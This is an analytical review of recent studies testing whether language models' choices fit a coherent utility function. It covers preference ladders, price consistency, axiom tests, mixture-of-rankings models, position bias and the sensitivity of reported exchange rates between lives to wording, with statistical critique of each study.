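A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may no longer fit once the outcomes change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making outcomes better or worse in small steps. If an agent prefers $A$ to $B$, and $A^+$ has more of whatever makes $A$ good, the agent should also prefer $A^+$ to $B$. An agent that prefers $A^+$ to $A$, $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $A^+$ has a preference cycle.

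Mazeika and colleagues had similarly varied quantities. They found that a model's utility for $N$ units of a good often followed the curve $a\ln(N) + b$, but they dropped any good that the curve fitted badly. Ajayi and colleagues instead varied quality or severity, and left out statements that differed only in an amount.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step "ladders". After checks by people and by another model, GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. They then had each model compare every step of every ladder with the same 30 outside statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. This produced 3,000 seven-point curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder statement as that statement improved. A curve passes the main test, *strict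 monotonicity*, if it never falls.

The table gives some of the results for the 16 models and settings. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Better step chosen within a ladder | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
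| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | Not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Average of all 16 | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they nearly always chose the better one. But on average, only 59.5% of their curves rose without a dip. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models recognise which version is better and respond to the difference, but lack the consistent ordering that coherent values require.

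### Are the dips incoherence?

The requirement is fair in principle, because even an agent that switches between rankings should meet it as long as every ranking puts the better step above the worse one. If only 97% of the rankings do so, then by the triangle inequality the agent's rate of choosing the ladder statement can drop by up to three percentage points from one step to the next. With 20 answers per question, the smallest observable drop is five points.

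But the test for strict monotonicity uses measured rates, which contain noise. Ajayi and colleagues give 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 as an example of a curve that passes. If those were an agent's true rates and we estimated each one from 20 independent answers, the measured curve would rise without a dip only about 40% of the time. This agent would therefore fail the test more often than the average model did, even though its true rates always rise.

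At temperature 0, a model usually gives the same reply each time it gets the same prompt. Repeated answers therefore vary little, but they are not independent, and each step yields little more than two separate answers, one for each order of the options. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking that places an outside statement between the third and fourth steps, and its curve depends on 14 prompts. If awkward wording gives it a 3% chance of answering each prompt wrongly, which is roughly how often models chose the worse of two steps within a ladder, about 26% of its curves will contain a dip. At 5%, about 39% will, close to the average of 40.5% that Ajayi and colleagues found.

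An error rate of 5% is plausible because comparisons with statements outside a ladder are harder than comparisons within it. Someone may be certain that a bicycle with a bell is better than the same bicycle without one, and still be torn between either bicycle and a pony. The near-perfect scores within ladders show that the models can tell the steps apart, but not that the difference between two steps is large compared with the effect of rewording a sentence.

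Ajayi and colleagues observe that models choose firmly in these comparisons, with rates near 0 or 1, but that their choices are inconsistent with one another. At temperature 0, however, a model that leans 51 to 49 towards an option picks it every time, so firm choices aren't evidence of strong preferences.

A flat curve also counts as monotonic, so a model that always chose the outside statement, however good the ladder statement became, would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity score, but its average curves were notably flat, and only 58% of its individual curves had a significant upward trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning responded to the steps much more often, so its curves had more chances to dip.

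The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a model with no training as an assistant. The researchers took its preferences from the probabilities it assigned to the answers, and counted even a tiny decrease as a fall. Such small dips are the more likely explanation for the low score, because the table's upward-trend test was significant for 87.4% of the model's curves. In an appendix, the researchers instead suggest that its preferences may run strongly in the wrong direction.

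Two further measures show that large reversals don't account for most of the failures. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounted for 93% of the variation in the rates, though rates that steadily fell would also score well on this measure. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted an equation to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which a model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the equation gave the first trial the higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. The paper defines measures that would separate chance dips from real reversals, such as the number of dips too large to be sampling error, but the results tables don't include them.

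Noise around a single utility scale could also explain why scores differ across topics. With reasoning on, the average score was 39% for ladders about personal freedom and 89% for those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect every topic equally, so the models must have absorbed real disagreements from their training data. But in both the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, errors are most common when two options are close in value. A topic should therefore produce more dips when its ladder statements are close in value to the outside statements, even if the language model has one fixed utility scale.

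The topics also have few ladders, with three for personal freedom, four for life and species, and one for religion, which was another of the weakest topics. All 30 curves for a ladder use the same seven sentences, so one badly worded step can spoil all of them. The checks on the ladders do not rule this out. GPT-5.5 examined whether each step changed only the intended feature. Of the 146 ladders it examined, nine were clearly sound at every step, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers did not discard ladders for being inconclusive, and they acknowledge that the models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

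Some of the failures are harder to attribute to random error. The hypothetical model with the fixed ranking would need an error rate of about 9% to score as low as the 41.3% that GPT-5.4 scored without reasoning, but GPT-5.4 chose the worse of two steps within a ladder only 1% of the time. Either its comparisons across topics are much noisier than its comparisons within a ladder, or its preferences across topics are inconsistent.

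Reasoning raised the score for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% for Nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for Mini, and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the full model. Its effect on other models was smaller and mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 gained four points and Nemotron 3 Super gained two, while GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Prices that do not add up

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) averaged repeated answers and tested the inconsistencies that remained, so random noise cannot explain them. They gave six models a short description of a user's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other showed two items with prices and asked how much the second item's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

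Suppose flight A costs \$300 and flight B costs \$450, and the model estimates that the user would pay up to \$400 for A and \$500 for B. A is then a bargain by \$100 and B by \$50, so B would have to cost \$50 less to be equally attractive. In general, if $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the most the user would pay and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the prices, the change should be

$$(v_B - p_B) - (v_A - p_A).$$

If the model instead answers that B could cost \$20 more, no single set of dollar values fits its answers. A program that books flights on the model's advice would choose A or B depending on which question it asked the model.

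Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for the set of dollar values that best fit the average answers. They split each model's data into nine groups, one for each description of a user. The remaining errors were too large to be chance in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. Depending on the model, between 42% and 88% of the direct comparisons differed significantly from the figure implied by the separate valuations. In 2% to 13% of cases, the direct comparison clearly favoured one item and the separate valuations clearly favoured the other.

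Most of the errors for flights and apartments were modest, at 1.6% to 6.1% of the average price. For hotels they were 19% to 45%, but this difference may come more from the study's design than from hotels themselves. For each group of flight questions, the fit could adjust the values of 19 flights to match 38 average answers. For each hotel group, it could adjust the values of only three rooms to match 23 answers, so it could absorb much less inconsistency. The number of significant failures is also an unreliable guide. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but the fewest significant failures, probably because its answers varied so much that inconsistencies were harder to detect.

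The models' answers were also inconsistent when Ford and colleagues split one comparison into several. The price change between A and C should equal the change from A to B plus the change from B to C. The share of significant failures ranged from 6% for Qwen to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, although few of them reversed which item ranked higher. In a small additional test, every model's errors were larger when a change was divided into 8 or 16 steps than when it was divided into two.

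This is strong evidence that the answers do not come from a single set of dollar values, but it is less direct about the models' own preferences, because the models were estimating what somebody else would pay. An expected-utility agent could be bad at that. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much they have already spent. A user on a tight budget could violate the equation without being inconsistent, though this is unlikely to explain why the models' answers to the two kinds of question pointed to different flights. People's stated prices also depend on the form of the question, and Ford and colleagues did not test people for comparison.

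### Testing the axioms one by one

Tak and colleagues designed a separate test for each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and scored models by the share of cases that satisfied the axiom. For transitivity, they used sets of three options, including moral ones. One set was a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they allowed "Indifferent" as an answer.

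In several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues found that models without reasoning often failed basic requirements, and decided against fitting utility functions to them.

Part of the explanation may be that many of these questions have answers that can be calculated. In the continuity test, where the goal is to make money, the lottery between \$30 and \$10 is worth more on average than the sure \$20 once the chance of \$30 exceeds 50%. A model that calculates this each time will switch exactly once, whereas a model that answers without calculating may switch more than once near that point. The improvement could therefore reflect better arithmetic as much as more settled preferences. The reasoning is also not always orderly. When Qwen3 8B was asked to choose between \$20 and \$30, it went back and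 forth over whether an AI can want money, concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", and then answered "\$30".

In later experiments, Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 4B a series of choices between a sure amount and a gamble, without giving it a goal. With reasoning on, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout rose above the sure amount. It took the stated probabilities nearly at face value and valued each extra dollar about equally. On these gambles, it behaved almost exactly like an expected-utility agent whose utility is money.

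The same model nearly always preferred a bet with known 50/50 odds to one with unknown odds and the same prize. A single such choice can be consistent with expected utility theory, because the model may assign the unknown bet a lower chance of winning. The choices violate Savage's axioms if the model avoids the unknown bet whichever side of it wins, because the two sides can't both have less than an even chance.

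Tak and colleagues also told the model to act as if it felt a particular emotion. When told to act afraid, it almost never gambled, but its score on the axioms fell only slightly. A model may therefore fit a utility function well under each of several instructions without any single function fitting its choices under all of them.

### Which models the evidence covers

None of the five studies tests the strongest models available in December 2026. Mazeika and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, the strongest of which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the cycle rate below 1% comes from systems now at least two years old. Wang and colleagues included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Ajayi and colleagues used the first two. Ford and colleagues tested the newest models in the five studies: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Tak and colleagues based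 most of their detailed results on Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6, the reports it issued with those models, include tests of which tasks the models choose. According to Wang and colleagues, these tests cover five task features, such as difficulty and harmlessness, and only one family of models. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

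### How a good fit and a broken axiom can both be true

The two kinds of result are compatible because a fit measures how many choices a utility function predicts correctly, while an axiom applies to every choice. Suppose an agent ranks ten options and follows its ranking for every pair except one, where it chooses the worst option over the best. A utility function predicts 44 of its 45 choices, or 98%, but the agent still violates transitivity in 8 of the 120 possible sets of three options. With 500 outcomes, a function that predicts 99% of an agent's choices still gets about 1,250 pairs wrong.

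The tests also concentrate on different comparisons. Two outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are usually far apart in utility, so a rough scale is enough to predict the choice. The ladders consist of small steps, and the continuity test passes through the point at which two options are equally good. Errors are most likely when options are nearly equal, so even a model whose choices follow one noisy utility scale will make many of them on these tests.

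A utility function that fits a model's answers to one kind of question may not fit its answers to another. Even a perfect ranking of 500 outcomes would not test independence or continuity, because both concern lotteries. In the study by Ford and colleagues, the clearest disagreements were between separate valuations and direct comparisons. One set of dollar values could perfectly fit a model's separate valuations while a different set perfectly fit its direct comparisons.

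## Are the cycles in their choices noise or several rankings mixed together?

If one set of dollar values fits a model's valuations and another fits its comparisons, the model may use different scales for different questions. It might also switch scales when the question stays the same. Its answers would then form cycles even though each one came from a consistent ranking, as with the professor who teaches in three buildings. Three studies have tested whether language models do this, and their results conflict.

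### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open-weight models, on five sets of five gambles. Three of the sets came from Tversky and two from a later experiment on people. Each pair of gambles within a set appeared in both orders and in six formats. The formats differed in how they wrote the prize and whether they gave the odds as a fraction or a percentage. Each model answered every prompt under ten random seeds, giving 60,000 choices in total.

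For every combination of model, gamble set and format, the researchers computed one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and one for a mixture of rankings. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against the weak condition. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all 11 came from models with chat or instruction training. Six of the 11 came from prompts that combined percentages with dollar signs. In most cases the mixture model had the highest Bayes factor.

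This is weaker support for mixtures than it seems, because Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders before testing. After pooling, a language model that always answers "Gamble 1" appears to choose each gamble half the time. With 20 pooled answers per pair, the Bayes factor is then nearly 20 for the mixture model and about 1 for weak stochastic transitivity. The choices of the base models, which have no chat training, consistently favoured the mixture model, but always answering "Gamble 1" would have produced the same result.

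### Fifty items and one noisy ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young make a more direct case for several rankings in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters labeling the options.

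Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the answers. They gave each item a *Borda count*, the average rate at which it beats the other 49, and fitted a curve that predicts each choice from the gap between two items' Borda counts. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve and measured how far the simulated and real choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. The real choices fell further short in nearly every case. They still did when the test was repeated separately for each wording and order, so pooling different prompts does not explain the difference.

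The size of the excess varied widely. It was typically 0.02 percentage points per triad for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but negligible. It was about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, though this is only one of 19,600 triads.

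The simulated choices also do not cover every agent with a single ranking. A model may always choose consistently between New York and Los Angeles but barely separate two mid-sized cities that are neighbours in its ranking. New York beats only one more city than Los Angeles does, so the gap in Borda count is similar for both pairs, and the curve gives them similar probabilities. This mismatch could make the expected number of violations too high or too low.

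### What the rejection rules out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain the choices. This goes too far even if their test is sound, because choices based on a single utility can violate the strong condition when some options are noisier than others.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, set out what strong stochastic transitivity requires. Choices satisfy it if and only if some utility function $u$ gives

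$$P_{xy} = F(u(x), u(y)),$$

where $F$ rises with the first utility and falls with the second. A violation shows that something besides the two utilities affects the choice, such as how easy the options are to compare.

In a 1969 experiment, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. The pairs came from a set of three rectangles, two with equal areas and one slightly larger. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the other had a different shape. When they compared the two equal rectangles, they picked each one 50% of the time. Given these results, strong stochastic transitivity would require them to pick the larger rectangle 85% of the time in both comparisons. Their choices violated this condition even though all three rectangles can be placed on a single scale by area.

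He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this by dividing the gap in utility by a distance $d(x,y)$, which is larger for options that are harder to compare:

$$P_{xy} = F\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{d(x,y)}\right).$$

They prove that choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy *moderate stochastic transitivity*. This means that if $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$ at least half the time, $x$ must beat $z$ at a higher rate than the smaller of those two, unless all three rates are equal. Such an agent has a complete ranking, since it chooses the option with the higher utility more often than not.

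The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted belongs to this family, with a distance of $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$, so the rejection doesn't rule it out. The rejection does rule out a single scale on which the probability of a choice depends only on the two utilities. Testing the moderate condition on the same data would be more informative, because a failure would rule out every Thurstone model.

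### How the mixture model works

Chawla and colleagues propose that their models switch between rankings. Their *noise-augmented mixture Bradley-Terry model* has three layers:

1. Each item has a score $\theta_i$, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.
2. With probability $\alpha$, the language model ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin. This allows for cases in which it says it can't decide and picks at random.
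3. There are up to five *components*, each with its own 50 scores and its own $\alpha$. For each question, the language model draws component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and answers accordingly.

With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

The researchers estimated all these quantities together, starting from a prior that favours a small number of components. They then summarised the weights as an effective number of components:

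$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right).$$

The count is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 2 when two rankings have equal weight. A split of 90% to 10% gives a count of about 1.4, so a rarely used ranking adds little.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
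| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Some components are easy to interpret. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the same model to human answers to the car dilemmas, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, corresponded to protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, corresponded to protecting doctors and executives at the expense of those groups. Gemma 4 31B had one component, which resembled the largest human one. Gemma 3 12B had two, which matched neither of these human components.

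To check whether the extra components were fitting noise, the researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden choices. They repeated this for each fifth. The mixture model matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry scale in most cases, with the largest gains on car dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes and city populations the gains were small or absent, even though the table shows several components for most models on both tasks.

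### Is it really several rankings?

In nine of the table's 28 cases, the effective number of components is about 1, yet the choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the test allows. OLMo 3 on half-lives had only one component but one of the largest excesses in the study, at almost 8 percentage points. A single Bradley-Terry scale with added coin tosses always satisfies the strong condition, so the fitted model can't explain the violations in these cases. Something else must produce them, and it could also be affecting the other 19 cases.

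Unequal noise is one possible explanation. In the mixture model of DeepSeek-R1's choices, Denver, the 19th-largest US city, ranks third in two components and 41st in the dominant one. DeepSeek-R1 may have several rankings of all 50 cities, or it may have one ranking and be very unsure about Denver. A Thurstone model can represent that uncertainty by giving Denver a large spread, whereas the mixture model has to add another full set of scores. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with Bradley-Terry scales that treat all items as equally noisy, so its better predictions aren't evidence for several rankings over one ranking with unequal noise. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate several rankings from noise that is correlated across items.

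The highest component counts are also the least certain. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four components reliably but did worse with five, and it failed when coin tosses dominated the choices. Three of the 28 estimates are above 4.4, close to the maximum of five.

### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues used a stricter test in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, for example a woman throwing her cat across the room or a girl defying her father by taking the car after curfew. Each act broke one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The vignettes were divided into six blocks, from the most to the least severe, and each block contained all 21 pairs of principles. Each model judged every block in two presentation orders,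 which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 altogether.

With reasoning turned off, the researchers read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token. They did not sample answers, so there was no sampling error. For each set of probabilities, they tested whether one order of the principles agrees with every choice at least half the time, whether one order agrees at least 90% of the time, and whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce exactly these probabilities.

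| Model | One order, at least 50% | One order, at least 90% | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues describe the transitive structure as partial and unstable, but it is still far from random. Only 0.24% of the roughly 2.1 million ways to settle 21 pairs are transitive, so random choices would almost never pass the first test. The 24 sets that failed it came close to passing. Fifteen of them had just one cyclic triad out of 35, whereas random choices would average almost nine, and none of the 24 had more than a dozen or so violations of any kind.

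All 13 sets that fit a mixture of rankings also fit a single ranking. None of the 24 sets with a cycle in the majority choices fits a mixture, so switching between rankings never fully explains a cycle in this study.

### Averages that create an order

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking of principles or the triads that violated transitivity in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, but the size of the change varied widely. In the nine cases where GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek gave a ranking under both orders, the two rankings disagreed on at most three of the 21 pairs. In the five such cases from the other three models, the rankings disagreed on 17 to 20 pairs. In the fourth block, for example, Grok ranked physical care first before the reversal and next to last after it.

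Such complete reversals are strange. A habit of answering "1" would flip the choices, but each ranking would then match the order in which the experimenters listed the principles. Llama 4 and Gemini ranked the same vignettes differently in the fifth block, and both rankings almost completely reversed, so this habit can't explain both. A mix-up between "1" and "2" in processing the answers would produce the same pattern, which makes the published probabilities worth checking before anyone relies on the total of 26.

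Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of AI values do. The averages for four of the five models fit both a single order and a mixture, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings from individual sets. GPT-5.2's matched its ranking in the fourth block. Gemini's average fit a mixture although none of its 12 sets did, which Wasson and colleagues call an *aggregation artifact*.

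Averaging has this effect because the linear ordering polytope, the solid that contains all mixtures of rankings, has no dents or holes. The average of two points inside it is always inside, and the average of two points outside it may be inside too. Suppose a model has the second professor's rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, and reversing the presentation turns them into 10%, 10% and 30%. No mixture can produce either set of rates, but their averages are all 50%, which a mixture can produce.

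Averaging can also create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the rates of choosing $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $x$ over $z$ are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a single order, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the pooled majorities form a cycle in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$.

### Why the studies disagree

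Pooling prompts probably explains part of the conflict. Chawla and colleagues controlled for wording and order when they tested for a single ranking, but they fitted their mixture model to counts pooled over all eight combinations of wording and order. If a language model ranks pedestrians differently depending on whether the prompt assigns it a role, the fit could show two components even though the language model never switches rankings under a fixed prompt. Wasson and colleagues analyzed each presentation order separately and found few mixtures until they averaged over the orders.

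The two studies also address different questions. Bradley-Terry choices and coin tosses are both mixtures of rankings, so any set of probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' model can produce lies inside the polytope. If a set of probabilities fails Wasson and colleagues' test, neither that model, with any number of components, nor a single Thurstone scale can reproduce it exactly. Five components may still predict choices better than one by approximating the probabilities more closely.

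An exact test counts even a very small miss as a failure. Suppose a model chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ 99.9% of the time, and $x$ over $z$ 99% of the time. The triangle inequality requires at least 99.8% for the last pair, so no mixture fits, although the model almost always follows one ranking. Llama 4's only decisive set failed the mixture test. The total of 13 out of 60 is therefore a poor guide to how many sets are close to a mixture, and a measure of distance from the polytope would be more useful. With six or more options, as here, failing the test also doesn't rule out a single utility scale. He and Natenzon construct six options whose choice probabilities satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity but fit no mixture.

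The source of the randomness differs too. When a model answers without reasoning, no step selects a ranking. As Buchanan and Foster point out, the architecture doesn't guarantee that the axioms hold, so they have to be tested. A model that reasons first could answer from a different principle each time, such as protecting the young or sparing people who obey the law. That would be much closer to drawing a ranking at random. Some of Chawla and colleagues' models reason before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest count on the car dilemmas. But Qwen 2.5, which doesn't, reached 4.48 on half-lives. Neither study compared the same model with reasoning on and off.

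No model appears in both studies, and the items are very different. Each principle in a block is represented by a single sentence, and the researchers relied on people's judgements of which principle that sentence violates.

There is fairly good evidence that many models' choices don't fit a single scale with equal noise, but only weak evidence that this is because the models switch between rankings. Unequal noise, pairs that are harder to compare and changes in the prompt could each produce much of the same data.

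### What several rankings would mean

If a model switches between rankings, no single utility function represents its choices over many trials, so it is correct to infer from its cycles that it is not an expected-utility agent. Each answer may still come from a complete and transitive ranking, but none of the three studies tested independence or continuity, which expected utility also requires.

How long each ranking lasts also matters. A model that draws a new ranking for every answer will make inconsistent choices within a conversation. If it keeps the same ranking until a task is finished, it could act like an expected-utility agent throughout that task, but a researcher who pooled answers from many conversations would still find cycles. Concluding from those cycles that the model is not an expected-utility agent would be correct for the model as a whole but misleading about its behavior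 in any one conversation.

An average ranking can mislead in a similar way, because a user receives one answer, not the average. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS had similar overall rankings on the car dilemmas, although some of their components disagreed. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had different overall rankings, although some of their components agreed.

On factual tasks, several rankings would reflect unstable beliefs rather than several sets of values. An example is a model that sometimes places Denver third and sometimes 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", and it can produce the same kind of cycle as a conflict between moral views.

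Researchers could test for switching more directly by asking several related questions in one conversation. If DeepSeek-R1 draws a whole ranking, whenever it places Denver above Chicago it should also place Denver above Boston, and its answers about other cities should change at the same time.

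## How much depends on the way the question is put?

Changes in the prompt can make a model's answers form a cycle even if the model never switches rankings under any one prompt. Whether this counts against the model depends on why the prompt made a difference. Suppose a model recommends a hotel with a pool over one with a gym, and later recommends the gym over the pool. There are at least three possible explanations:

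- *A measurement artifact.* The hotels swapped places between the two prompts, and the model answered "A" both times.
- *A change of circumstances.* The later prompt mentioned that the traveller can't swim.
- *A change of role.* The later prompt told the model to answer as a personal trainer.

If a model chooses a different hotel when the question is reworded, its preferences may be inconsistent, but three other explanations would look the same in a table of choices. The switch may be an artifact of the wording, in which case it doesn't show which hotel the model prefers. The new wording may have changed the circumstances, and the model may have one stable preference, such as for a pool if the traveller can use it. Or the wording may have changed the model's role, so that the answers come from two characters, each of whom may be perfectly consistent.

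### Answering "A" both ways

When a model picks the same letter in both orders, Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifferent between the options and average over the two orders. They give two reasons. First, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between \$3,000 and a car, but it takes the money in both orders at \$10,000 and the car in both orders at \$1,000. The letter therefore seems to determine its answer only when the options are close in value. Second, across many models, averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices that were not used in the fitting.

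We would also expect both findings if position worked like a bonus added to the score of whichever option comes first. Suppose a model's score for the car is 1 higher than its score for the money, so that without any bonus it would choose the car 73% of the time. With a bonus of 4, it chooses the car 99% of the time when the car comes first and 5% when it comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference. If a researcher asks ten times in each order, the car will get exactly half the answers in about 59% of such experiments.

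Testing smaller changes in the sum would help distinguish these explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between \$3,000 and the car, another \$100 should make it prefer the money. If it still answers "A" in both orders at every sum from \$2,000 to \$6,000, it can't be indifferent throughout, because it surely prefers \$6,000 to \$2,000. It would have either a position bonus or a preferential gap. The three sums Mazeika and colleagues report are too far apart for this test.

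As long as the bonus is the same in both orders, averaging always puts the better-liked option above 50%. So the average gets the direction of the preference right but understates its strength.

### How much a position is worth

A critic on LessWrong, a forum for discussions of rationality and AI, suggested measuring the bias instead of averaging it away. Researchers would estimate two utilities for each outcome, one for when it appears as option A and one for when it appears as option B. They could then calculate how many dollars or lives a position is worth to the model. The critic suspected the answer would be "many", but found the argument about indifference persuasive and wasn't sure the proposal was a good idea.

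This kind of redescription can excuse any behaviour, so it is a weak defence of coherence, but it is useful for measurement. Wang and colleagues do something similar when they fit one position effect for each model alongside the strength of its preference for each task. The table converts some of their estimates into odds between two equally preferred options.

| Model | Quora-style questions | Professional tasks |
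|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 to 1 for the first | 257 to 1 for the first |
| Mistral Large | 4 to 1 for the second | 62 to 1 for the first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 to 1 for the second | 40 to 1 for the second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 to 1 for the second | 3 to 1 for the first |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 to 1 for the second | 1.6 to 1 for the second |

Models that can reason before answering had much smaller biases. On professional tasks, their average bias was equivalent to odds of about 1.8 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for models that never reason.

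Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tend to choose the second of two questions but the first of two professional tasks. If position bias is a way of expressing indifference, these models express it differently for questions and tasks. That is possible, but the bias looks more like a side effect of how a model processes long and short prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer task descriptions may amplify it.

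Wang and colleagues remove the position effect when they calculate how much a model likes each task, but still count it as incoherence when they look for cycles. The same model can therefore have a sensible ranking of tasks and a high cycle rate. The raw cycle count reasonably describes a model's behaviour, because a user who asks a question once gets an answer that includes the bias, not an average over both orders. But as a measure of inconsistent preferences among tasks, the count includes measurement error from the position effect.

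Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern in twelve models that chose between investment portfolios. The models nearly always satisfied transitivity, and they rejected portfolios that were worse in every respect. But a model could value a portfolio differently if the researchers moved it to another position or added a third portfolio that no sensible investor would choose. These changes mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another. They reversed the preference only when the model was already close to indifferent.

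### Exchange rates between lives

Strength of preference matters most when researchers turn it into a number. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted their usual curve, $a\ln(N) + b$, to the utility of saving $N$ people from each group. Two numbers of people are equivalent if they have the same utility. If two groups have the same $a$, this happens when

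$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}.$$

The ratio grows exponentially with the gap in utility, so a moderate gap becomes a large difference in the apparent value of a life. For example, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

The LessWrong critic reran some of these experiments with the released code. In the original prompt, the model chooses which of two states of the world it would prefer, such as one in which 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness or one in which 500 Muslims are. The critic rewrote the prompt to say explicitly that the 500 Muslims die in the first option and the 600 Christians die in the second. GPT-4o's results changed a great deal.

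| Value of one life | Original wording | With the cost spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
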